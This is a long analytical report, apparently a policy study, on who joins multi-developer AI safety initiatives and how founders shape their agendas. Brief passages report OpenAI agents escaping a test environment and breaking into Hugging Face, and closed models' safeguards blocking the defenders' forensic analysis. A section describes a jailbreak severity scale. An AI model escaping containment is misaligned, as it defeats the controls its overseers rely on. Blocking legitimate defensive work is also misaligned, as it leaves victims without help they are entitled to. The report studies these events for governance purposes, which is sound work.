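| Accord and Paris Call | 2 | 14 | 14% | 2 of 6 |
| Accord and Alliance | 2 | 41 | 5% | 2 of 6 |
| Paris Call and Alliance | 2 | 45 | 4% | 2 of 10 |
| FMF and Alliance | 1 | 42 | 2% | 1 of 6 |

These figures count only the original Seoul signatories and the companies that signed the whole EU code. If SpaceX and xAI counted as separate companies, the Accord and the alliance would share only Nvidia, 1 of 42. Red Hat belongs to IBM but appears separately in the alliance's list, so counting by corporate group would also change the totals slightly.

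Differences in size explain part of the low overlap with the alliance. Even if all six FMF members joined the 37-member alliance, the overlap would be only 6 of 37, or 16 per cent. The last column is therefore more useful for comparing a small initiative with a large one. By that measure, a third of the Accord's members belong to the alliance, which does not suggest two separate camps.

The overlap between the FMF and the Accord shows that the same few American developers tend to appear in small, selective initiatives. It doesn't show that they prefer to work together, because the FMF's capability test favours large developers and the White House chose whom to bring together. Membership lists also don't show whether an absent company, such as Microsoft or Amazon in the case of the Accord, refused to join or was never asked. Shared membership isn't evidence that two initiatives coordinate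 or that their members are safer.

Organisers can predict more from the lists if they compare a company's earlier choices with its later ones. Eight of the sixteen original Seoul signatories went on to sign the whole EU code. Five of those eight later signed the Paris Call, but none of the other eight did. Whether a developer signed the whole EU code was therefore a much better guide to its decision in Paris than its Seoul signature, which all sixteen had given. The numbers are small, and companies with many European customers may have had more reason to sign both European texts. Still, an organiser planning another European pledge could reasonably begin with the companies that signed the code.

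### Why companies refused or signed only in part

The AI Act changes what a developer should weigh when deciding whether to sign the EU code, because the Act applies to developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU whether or not they sign. Since a developer has to cover the cost of complying with the law either way, it should compare the benefit of signing with only the code's costs beyond the legal minimum. The Commission offered signatories more legal certainty and a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, while other developers have to show by their own means that they comply.

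Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. In terms of the joining condition, he claimed that the extra cost of signing was high and the promised legal certainty was worth little. If Meta believed both claims, it had no reason to sign, however seriously it took safety.

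xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but objected to the rest, describing the copyright provisions as an overreach and other parts as harmful to innovation. Since the company signed the chapter on severe risks, its refusal of the others can't be counted as a rejection of safety rules. Developers that train models on text and images from the internet have an obvious commercial interest in weak copyright rules. Organisers could attract more companies by letting them sign each chapter separately, but those companies would then be free to leave out the most expensive promises.

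Google signed the whole code despite similar complaints. It warned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe, and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. Public objections are therefore a poor guide to whether a company will join. Google may have gained more from signing than Meta would have, because it sells cloud services to many European businesses, which may value a supplier's signature. Neither company has confirmed this explanation.

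There is less evidence about why both companies stayed out of the Paris Call. BetaKit reported their absence but gave no reason from either company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the US government didn't sign, which may have made American developers hesitant to endorse a foreign government's text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed.

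Google had at least been part of the earlier discussions. SecurityWeek reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, attended a working lunch on AI at the G7 summit in June. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the November meeting followed contacts made at that summit. Executives from only seven AI companies took part in November, in person or by video, so at least three of the ten signatories endorsed the text without an executive taking part. Attendance therefore does not reliably predict who will sign.

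The content of the Paris Call doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Google and Meta had accepted a promise at Seoul that was stricter on paper. Signatories there agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce (Hemmadi, 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*). The Paris Call has no shared risk limits. But each company at Seoul could define its own thresholds, and in 2024 few people expected a model to reach them soon. After the break-ins of 2026, a promise about halting dangerous systems was much more likely to affect a company's current products.

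Meta did sign the Accord, which the US president convened, and it belongs to the FMF. So Meta doesn't reject all joint initiatives, even though Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on the pace of development. Its choices fit a company that values good relations with its own government and sees less benefit in European commitments. Other motives would also explain these choices, however, because the Accord and the EU code also differ in subject and in how much they demand.

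Business models may also partly explain who joins. The alliance promotes open-source security tools, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so they may see the alliance as helping their competitors. But Microsoft joined even though it sells access to closed models, and Meta and Mistral AI were not among the founders despite having released prominent open-weight models.

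### The place of Chinese developers

Of the six initiatives in the table, only the Seoul commitments had any Chinese members or signatories on the dates listed. A Chinese developer is unlikely to join the FMF while some members use it to combat the copying of their models in China. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. In January 2025, eight months after Seoul, the United States added Zhipu.ai to its trade-restriction list, making technical cooperation with the company legally riskier. A public pledge avoids most of these problems because signatories don't have to exchange anything.

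The alliance's founders had a practical reason to want Chinese participation. When Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked some of its forensic work. The company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. Nvidia cited this episode in its case for the alliance, but the 37 founders included no Chinese developer, and they could use GLM 5.2 without admitting Zhipu.ai.

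In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared these with the Seoul commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) and found substantial similarities. A Chinese developer can therefore make many of the same promises at home, with its own government's approval and without joining a body that its American rivals control. Organisers who want Chinese developers to accept a common standard will probably have more success aligning the two texts than inviting the companies into a forum like the FMF.

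## Checking the founding group for bias: evidence from public-private innovation ecosystems

Organisers tend to fill the first seats in a new initiative with companies and experts they already know. These founding members decide on the charter and the first projects, so an imbalance among them can persist after the launch. Some of the most relevant evidence on how such imbalances arise comes from innovation ecosystems, which are sets of firms, researchers and public bodies whose contributions must fit together for a new technology to have value.

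### Four biases in a European initiative

*The genesis of public-private innovation ecosystems* (Asplund, Björk and colleagues, 2021) examined a new pan-European public-private initiative on cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and controls physical equipment, as in a driverless car. The abstract reports four biases but gives no sample size or effect sizes, so the biases could be slight or severe.

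The initiative favoured established firms. They are easier for organisers to find, and they can spare staff for meetings that may lead nowhere. But they may have little reason to develop a technology that would replace their own products.

It also favoured complement challenges, which are problems in a product that customers need alongside the main one. An example is a problem in the detailed road maps that a driverless car relies on, as opposed to a fault in the car. Competitors can often work on such problems together without revealing much about their main products, which may explain the preference.

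The other two biases concerned the participants. The engineers tended to know how companies in several domains, such as cars, aviation and healthcare, turn technology into products, while the researchers tended to know this for only one domain. The initiative therefore probably depended on company engineers for much of its knowledge across industries, and the academics were less able to check what the engineers told them.

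This pattern can arise without anyone intending it. *Problematizing the Service Portfolio of Digital Innovation Hubs* (Asplund, Macedo and Sassanelli, 2021) suggests that collaborations tend over time to pair narrowly focused academics with firms that combine existing technologies, with each side bringing something the other lacks.

### How public leaders could smother an ecosystem

A public body can support a new technology before any company expects to profit from it. Asplund and colleagues warn that this advantage may be lost if the participating firms can't commit to bringing the technology to market. They add that the people usually active at the founding are not ideal for solving this problem, and that increasingly connected public leaders could "smother" the ecosystem.

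The abstract doesn't describe the mechanism, but plausibly more and more introductions and decisions pass through the leaders. Members would then deal with the leaders instead of each other, and projects would shift towards what public institutions need. Closer ties would thus weaken the loose coupling that lets members respond to one another while making their own decisions.

As a remedy, the study recommends bringing in well-connected, multidisciplinary researchers as brokers, who link groups that have little direct contact. Such a researcher could take a problem from one industry to a company in another that has already solved it, without going through the leaders and without a product to sell. But the founding group attracted mainly researchers who knew a single domain, so organisers would have to seek brokers out. The abstract does not report a test of whether brokers work.

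The later paper on digital innovation hubs describes public leadership more concretely. These hubs help smaller European companies adopt digital technology, and many are centred on research institutions. In the network of eight hubs that Asplund, Macedo and Sassanelli studied, companies mostly had links to a hub and not to one another. Seven of the hubs identified a total of 65 funding opportunities around them, but listed only eight funding services among the most important help they offered. The authors attribute this to the hubs' academic leaders, who preferred funding that also suited their research.

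The hubs did reach newcomers when they offered money through open calls. The 35 proposals they accepted in two calls involved only seven companies they already knew. This suggests that an open, funded call can counter the habit of recruiting acquaintances. The calls also created extra work, because many of the newcomers came from industries the hubs did not understand well.

Personal contacts still mattered in other ways. The researchers interviewed 20 of about 100 companies that had applied to join a related programme. Most of the 20 had close ties to a university, often through a founder who had worked there, and used them to get advanced training at little or no cost. A company without such a contact would have found it harder to get the same help.

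### How funders choose a consortium

Public funders have to judge a group before it has done any work. They often require a research consortium to include knowledge users, the organisations meant to apply the results. Applicants can easily list such partners in a proposal, so funders need to know whether those partners will stay involved.

*The role of knowledge users in public–private research programs* (Hessels, Wardenaar and colleagues, 2014) uses archived records from 37 Dutch programmes that received grants in 2004 to compare users' involvement in each proposal with their later involvement and financial contributions. On average the two were closely associated, though some programmes differed substantially from their plans. The paper concludes that funders can reasonably select consortia by their proposals, but need strict rules to ensure that users pay what they promised.

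The sums were large enough for broken promises to matter. According to Wardenaar's *Organizing Collaborative Research*, the whole scheme was worth €802 million, an average of nearly €22 million per programme. One of its climate programmes had an annual budget of €10 million, half from the subsidy and half from co-funding.

All 37 programmes had already won funding, so the study can't show how rejected consortia would have performed. The association also doesn't prove that early involvement caused later commitment, since users with a strong interest in a subject would probably have taken part at both stages. It is still useful to someone assembling a safety initiative because, whatever the cause, a hospital network or power company that helps write the plan is more likely to take part later than one that only lets its name be used.

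### What companies want from a standards body

Organisers may recruit acquaintances because they believe companies prefer to join people they know. *Competing Standard-Setting Organizations* (Wiegmann, Eggers and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to test that belief. The researchers asked 141 standardisation professionals to choose between imaginary standards bodies for the Internet of Things, the network of household and industrial devices that exchange data. Each person made eight choices, each from four bodies. The bodies differed in eight features, such as cost and voting rules.

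The researchers used a logit model, which estimates how much each feature adds to a body's appeal. If two bodies differ in only one feature, and their scores for it are *d* apart, the odds of choosing the higher-scoring body are *e*<sup>*d*</sup> to 1. An annual cost of $15,000 scored 0.324 and a cost of $90,000 scored −0.324, a difference of 0.648. The odds are therefore about 1.9 to 1, so roughly 66 per cent would choose the cheaper body. The table applies the same calculation to all eight features.

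| Feature | Preferred version | Alternative | Expected share choosing the preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of taking part | $15,000 | $90,000 | 66% |
| Time to develop a standard | One year | Three years | 61% |
| Range of members | All affected industries and government | Mainly the respondent's own industry | 60% |
| Voting rights | Do not depend on fees | Depend on fees | 59% |
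| Licensing of members' patents | On fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | No requirement | 57% |
| Charge for using the standard | No | Yes | 55% |
| Past collaboration | With a third of members | With none | 53% |
| Entry criteria for new members | Yes | No | 51%, too close to an even split to be statistically significant |

Respondents cared much more about the range of members than about having worked with them before. The average respondent liked the broadest option best, although Wiegmann and colleagues had expected interest to fall once a body became very broad, because each member would have less influence. If these answers predict real behaviour, organisers can invite members who have not worked together before without making their initiative much less attractive.

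The effect of cost varied with company size. Among respondents outside information technology whom the researchers reached through formal standards organisations, by the same calculation, 76 per cent at smaller companies would choose the cheaper body, compared with 67 per cent at companies with more than 5,000 employees. A high fee could therefore tilt a founding group towards large companies even if the admission rule treats everyone alike. The preference for equal votes largely disappeared among those reached through two industry consortia.

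The experiment recorded hypothetical choices, and respondents had to pick exactly one body each time, whereas a real company can join several or none. More than half of the respondents worked in Germany, and people with a strong interest in the subject were probably more likely to answer. The study also excluded bodies that were still being set up, so it is better evidence about how to attract later members than about why founders come together.

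### Who gets to chair

A group with balanced membership can still have one-sided leadership. In many standards bodies, the chair of a working group decides whether to accept a technical contribution and whether the group has reached consensus. Chairs are expected to be neutral, but a member company usually pays their salary.

Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied whether people win leadership positions because of who they are or whom they work for. They compared 3GPP, which develops mobile network standards and whose participants represent member organisations, with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and is open to anyone. The data covered 43,209 individuals, with 310,685 meeting attendance records and 19,022 observations of someone chairing a working group.

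Experience and expertise influenced appointments most at both organisations. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances at the IETF, the more open of the two, but had no significant effect at 3GPP. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that balanced representation of competing interests may protect merit-based appointments better than openness to individuals does.

Two organisations are too few to establish this, since they differ in more than their entry rules. Experience also depends partly on an employer's wealth, because someone has to pay for years of travel and meetings, so large companies could dominate the pool of qualified candidates even if each appointment is fair. Baron's research centre has received funding from Qualcomm and Intel, which have commercial interests in standards.

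### The US AI Safety Institute's consortium

The closest AI counterpart to the European initiative is a consortium that the US government set up alongside its AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited applications in November 2023. Any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute could apply, according to the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (NIST, 2023). Applicants wrote a letter of interest describing their proposed role, their expertise and the resources they would bring. NIST selected from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Those selected then had to sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST.

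This procedure favours organisations whose staff watch for government notices and can respond quickly, though it doesn't openly favour incumbents. NIST initially asked for letters by 2 December, a month after the notice. By 15 January 2024 it had received more than 600, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

In February 2024, NIST (2024) published a list of 224 inaugural members, with one entered twice. The list does not sort members by type, but judging by their names, about half are companies and 38 are universities or university centres. Three are government bodies, and most of the others are non-profits and trade associations. The list includes the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), all six of its member companies, and small groups that test advanced models, such as METR and Apollo Research. It does not include xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese developer,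 though it doesn't show who applied.

The consortium therefore reached well beyond the leading developers, but it represented the people AI affects less evenly. The list includes seven banks but only one trade-union body, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a provisional member. Several civil-rights organisations, including UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance, also joined. A membership list can't show who did most of the work, since a small consultancy and Google each count as one entry.

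On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. By then it had brought together more than 280 organisations. The AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation almost a year earlier, as MeriTalk reported. Some of the earlier safety work continues, and one of the six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security.

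Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST chose some of the new focus areas to suit "current domestic priorities". Members that had joined to work on safety could accept the new purpose or leave. This resembles the overbearing public leadership that Asplund and colleagues describe as a danger, but the cause was probably a change of government policy rather than the leaders' growing network of contacts.

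New applicants can write at any time, including from abroad, and must pass internal screening. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their role in public only in a paragraph approved by NIST, and should submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publication. These rules limit the publicity a company can gain by joining, but may also discourage members from criticising the consortium. In late July 2026, NIST expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August.

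### How well the European findings apply to AI

The preference for incumbents is the finding most likely to apply to AI safety initiatives, because large AI developers, like large engineering companies, have the contacts, staff and money to join early. The FMF's capability test also favours them, so a high share of incumbents there is partly a result of the admission rule rather than a hidden bias.

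The consequences may differ for AI safety bodies, because most of them are meant to limit what their members do, whereas the European initiative was meant to bring a technology to market. An innovation project that leaves out a newcomer could miss its best idea. A safety body needs incumbents in a way that an innovation project may not, because without the leading developers it would have few dangerous models to restrain. The risk is that these incumbents write rules that suit their own products and practices.

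The warning about public leaders applies to few AI initiatives. Member companies fund the FMF and fill its board, so no government can stifle it. The warning applies better to the NIST consortium, and perhaps to the White House Accord if officials continue to set its deadlines. One dominant company might have a similar effect on a private body, but the European study contains no evidence of that.

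Complement challenges have a reasonable equivalent in AI. Companies that use a model also need security tools, monitoring software and ways to verify who is operating an agent. Rival developers can work on these without disclosing how they train their models. The Open Secure AI Alliance fits this pattern, but the FMF also works on dangerous capabilities in the models themselves. There isn't enough evidence to say AI safety bodies generally prefer to work on complements.

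The finding about engineers and researchers is the hardest to apply to AI. AI developers employ many researchers of their own, so the line between the two groups is less clear than in cyber-physical systems. An engineer who works on a general-purpose model may also know little about the hospitals or power companies that use it. A founder should therefore ask participants which industries they have worked in, rather than infer this from their job titles.

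### A check for founders

Before they settle the charter, founders can list the groups that the initiative's decisions will affect, compare that list with the members of the founding group, and record who recruited each member. None of the studies above tested this check, but founders can use it to look for the problems those studies describe.

Suppose twelve people are planning an initiative on how developers should respond when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems. The founders begin with the people who would have to follow the rules or would be affected by the results, whether or not those people could become members.

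| Affected group | Its stake in the rules | People in the room |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Must stop the agent and report what happened | 7 |
| Cloud providers | May hold the records that investigators need | 2 |
| Security companies | Help to contain the intrusion | 2 |
| Independent researchers | Study the causes and check the developers' accounts | 1 |
| Organisations that agents have broken into | Suffer the damage and need prompt warnings | 0 |
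| Public agencies that handle cyberattacks | Warn other possible victims | 0 |

Although the groups don't need equal numbers of seats, the developers hold a majority here, and the organisations that suffer the damage have no one to argue for faster warnings. If confidentiality or the law prevents a group from joining, the founders can consult it on drafts instead. They should record the reason for each gap so that later members can judge whether it still holds.

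Founders can also check whether the companies in the founding group are typical of those that qualify. Suppose 20 companies meet the admission rule and six of them are incumbents. If the founders drew six companies at random, they would get five or more incumbents only about once in 456 draws. A real founding group with five incumbents is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance. The founders may have had good reasons for choosing it, but they should be able to state them.

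The recruitment record can show that a group is narrower than its membership list suggests. Suppose a group has twelve people. One founder invited four of them, and those four invited three more. Another founder invited one person, and only two people joined through an open call. Eight of the twelve then belong to a single chain of contacts. They may still disagree with each other, but the organisers shouldn't treat their agreement as eight independent opinions.

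The record should name individuals as well as organisations, and list each person's employer and the industries they know. NIST already requires each member of its consortium to name everyone who takes part, even informally. Founders can then see whether one company's employees hold most of the chairs, and whether anyone knows enough industries to act as a broker.

If the check finds a gap, the founders can hold an open call and pay small organisations' costs, as the European hubs did by funding the proposals they accepted. They can also leave some seats and chair positions vacant until the newcomers arrive. A year later, they should repeat the comparison using attendance and contributions instead of the original list, because some of the Dutch programmes differed substantially from their plans.

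## Tracing how early members shape the agenda

Founders can steer an initiative by defining its scope, choosing its first projects, funding research, settling its vocabulary and deciding who joins next. A list of founding members doesn't show who decides what the group works on. To find out, an observer has to trace particular choices from the people who made them to the documents, grants and tools that resulted.

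### Why first choices last

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations keep features from the time of their founding. Industries that took shape before the factory age, such as farming, still relied more on unpaid family labour in the mid-twentieth century than newer industries did. Stinchcombe offered three explanations. The original form may still be the most efficient. The organisation's members may have acquired interests, habits and beliefs that protect that form. Or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive without improving.

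The last explanation fits a safety forum well, because a forum with regular fees from a few large companies won't close just because another body has a better agenda. The first explanation is a reason for critics to be cautious, since an early choice can last simply because it was good.

Later studies tested the idea on companies. In *Building the Iron Cage*, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton (1999) found that young Silicon Valley technology companies whose founders had favoured a bureaucratic style later employed more managers and administrators than comparable companies. In *The Pressure of the Past*, Christopher Marquis (2003) found that American companies in places where local business networks had formed before air travel still shared directors locally more than companies elsewhere did, long after flying had become routine.

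These results are a reason to look for persistence in AI safety bodies, but those bodies are young and may behave differently. Founders were also not randomly assigned to companies, so a founder who likes bureaucracy might have chosen a business that needs it.

### From the FMF's founders to its outputs

When the founders announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, they gave it four aims: to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. According to its annual report for 2024–2025, the FMF now has three mandates, which closely match the first three aims but leave out the fourth.

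The FMF now works mainly on severe threats to public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2023 the founders also wanted to coordinate research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the FMF has no separate workstream for it today. The founders' general aims have mostly lasted, but their first list of research topics was a poor guide to the FMF's later work.

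The annual report lists 13 publications.

| Workstream | Publications | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Bio | 3 issue briefs | Types of biosafety test, which results to publish, and when a model needs more safeguards |
| AI-Cyber and AI Security | 2 issue briefs | Basic security practices and the use of AI in cyber defence |
| Frontier AI Frameworks | 4 issue briefs and 4 technical reports | How companies test models, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors |

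Eight of the 13 publications concern frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by May 2024, before these publications appeared. The FMF therefore turned a method that most of its founders already used into guidance for others. Newcomers save time by copying a method that works, but they adopt its assumptions too, such as the idea that each company sets its own thresholds.

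The FMF's July 2024 brief on security practices likewise describes how companies currently protect their models. A baseline drawn from members' existing practice is unlikely to require much that they don't already do.

The AI Safety Fund extended the founders' influence to research outside their companies, though four philanthropic donors shared the cost. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The recipients worked on biosafety tests and on ways to assess dangerous capabilities and detect deceptive behaviour in models. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of more than $470,000, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content.

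One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with virus research. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Developers need such tests for their own frameworks, so the grants served the founders' priorities. The grants also served the public, because regulators and academic researchers can use SecureBio's test.

A change of management allows a rough check on the founders' influence over the fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the money until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF then took over. The second round of grants extended to synthetic content, a subject outside the FMF's workstreams. This is only weak evidence that the members did not try to narrow the agenda, because fake images and videos had also become a more pressing problem by then. The FMF plans to spend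 the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects, and its choice of projects will be better evidence of the members' influence.

The terms an initiative's founders use can spread beyond it. Within about two years, a few companies' description of their own practice had become a legal term. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", the name the FMF uses. The Seoul commitments had also asked for safety frameworks, so the FMF was not the only influence.

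The FMF's language also affects what outsiders can learn. One of its briefs on biological risk sets out members' early thinking on which test results developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Developers have good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But the companies that proposed these categories also produce the results that outsiders would want to check.

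At its launch, the FMF planned to set up an advisory board within months, according to Fortune (2023), but its annual report doesn't mention one. Without one, outsiders have fewer ways to question the agenda from within. The FMF's scope also reinforces its admission rule. When a forum limits itself to severe risks from the most capable models, the developers of those models become the obvious experts, and the capability test admits more companies like them.

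### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is when attackers could use it for cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a shared scale, assessors rate the same jailbreak differently and companies may fix minor problems before serious ones. Assessors score four features from zero to three and combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. One feature is capability gain, which scores zero if attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere. The same jailbreak could therefore receive a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 if such help becomes available in the meantime.

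Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* noted that the scale closely resembles one that Anthropic, a founding member, proposed in July 2026. The two scales use almost the same four features.

| What assessors score | Anthropic's proposal | The FMF's scale |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
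| How easily an attacker can put it to use | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

Tom's Hardware could not confirm that one led to the other. But Anthropic wrote in July that it had begun developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Those three companies all belong to the FMF, which makes a direct link likely. The resemblance may also come partly from a common source, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate software flaws by severity and ease of exploitation.

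Anthropic had an immediate reason to want such a scale. It proposed the scale after an incident that left its model Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. Quartz (2026) described the proposal in an article on the lifting of export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic argued that a scale would let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak in consistent terms. A developer could then show officials that a particular jailbreak was minor and didn't justify withdrawing a model.

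Security teams would benefit too, because they could deal with the worst jailbreaks first. The benefit to the public depends on whether the low ratings are accurate. The FMF plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to review them in consultation with its members. Comparing those comments with the next version could show how much outsiders can change a standard that members wrote.

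### Whose interest the work against copying serves

The founders' 2023 announcement of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) did not mention adversarial distillation, but by April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were trying to detect it through the FMF. Bloomberg's account of this work relies mainly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). The evidence is therefore stronger for OpenAI's involvement than for Google's or Anthropic's.

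The companies fear that copies will undercut their prices and take their customers, and they consider the copies a national security risk. Copies also raise a safety concern, because they may reproduce a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But if safety were the main purpose, one would expect the FMF to warn developers outside the forum and publish evidence on how safe the copies are. Neither news report mentions either step.

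Distillation is also an ordinary technique that AI laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models. They let outside developers use it for products that don't compete with theirs. The members object to distillation that breaks their terms of service, which is a commercial complaint even when the copied model is also dangerous.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees the practice differently. When an interviewer asked him whether using rivals' models to improve another system was robbery, he replied, "That's called competition," according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. Nvidia sells chips to many developers and does not belong to the FMF. A forum founded by chipmakers would probably not have taken up this work.

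### The same break-in, a different agenda

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and closed American models then blocked some of Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack. Hugging Face did not know at that point who the attacker was, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). People worried about the escape would want stricter testing and containment, while those worried about the blocked analysis would want defenders to have tools that no supplier can restrict.

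The Open Secure AI Alliance focused on the second failure. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, argues that defenders need open models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. It urges policymakers to recognise open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It concedes that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry similar risks. That argument is incomplete, because only the developer of a closed model can cut off a user or withdraw the model.

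The alliance plans to address the first failure with common standards for secure test environments and better records of what agents do, according to Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance*. Bluewin also explains the split over open models in commercial terms. Nvidia sells the hardware that models run on, so a wider range of models means more potential demand for its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not join, might gain if governments restricted open alternatives to their closed systems. Two months later, these three developers were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), whose first task would be to evaluate advanced models.

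The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes the same case for open tools. The foundation supports open-source software, so it had reached this view long before the break-in. The break-in gave the founders a strong example, but they probably did not need it to decide what they wanted.

At first, the alliance had announced neither a single integrated platform nor a release schedule, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). By 4 August it had more than 120 members and was drafting guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under this proposal, members would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, inform those affected and publish recommendations, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

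All five companies named as contributors to the draft (Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat) were among the 37 founders. Most newcomers had hardly had time to contribute, but they would be commenting on a draft whose structure the founders had already chosen. Hugging Face's role in the drafting probably helps explain why the guidelines cover warnings to victims, which an exchange limited to developers has less reason to include.

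Nvidia also influences the alliance through its software. Cisco built a security layer on top of OpenShell, Nvidia's program for restricting what an agent can do, and Okta is developing ways for agents in OpenShell to connect securely to business applications. CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's models for cyber defence. Other companies can inspect and change open software, so Nvidia can't force them to follow its plans. But the more tools they build on OpenShell, the harder it is to replace.

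Amazon joined on 4 August, eight days after the launch, but a later version of the founding statement lists it among more than 100 "inaugural partners". Saving dated copies of membership lists therefore helps in tracing founders' influence, because an organisation can extend this label to companies that joined after the first decisions.

### When civil society has a seat

A mixed membership is one remedy for a narrow agenda. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised to share its leadership equally with people from outside the companies. Its agenda became much broader than the FMF's. In 2019, for instance, it published a report that found serious shortcomings in the software American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The founders could accept this subject fairly easily because their main products did not depend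 on such software.

In October 2020 the digital-rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI. It wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to campaign for one, because companies selling facial recognition had seats in it.

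The founders had limited the Partnership's scope in 2016 by declaring that it did not intend to lobby governments. A defender could reasonably answer Access Now's complaint about the ban by saying that the Partnership existed to bring together groups that disagree, and that campaigning for a ban was never part of its purpose. That doesn't answer the complaint about consultation, because companies can consult civil society without lobbying. One resignation can't show whether other non-profits had more success, but it does suggest that outsiders can add subjects to a body's agenda without gaining much influence over its member companies.

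### A council for companies that use AI

Companies left out of existing bodies can also found their own. On 19 November 2026, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. They use AI in their businesses and want more influence over the rules for it. The council's members are not competing AI developers, so it is not a multi-developer initiative, but its complaints indicate what the developers' agendas omit.

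In an open letter, the council argued that corporate America had been "left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). As an example, John Bailey, an adviser to the council, said that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses must deal with the consequences. The SAFE guidelines would address part of this problem if they led developers to warn affected customers. Large companies such as JPMorgan could also demand such warnings in their contracts, though smaller customers have less bargaining power.

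In Bailey's other example, a developer abruptly switches off a model to solve a safety problem, which may create new dangers for companies that have built the model into critical systems. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to have mechanisms for halting their models. Both positions are reasonable, and an agenda set by developers and these companies together might cover backup systems and notice periods as well as ways to halt a model. Developers alone have less reason to work on backups and notice, because much of the harm from an interruption falls on their customers.

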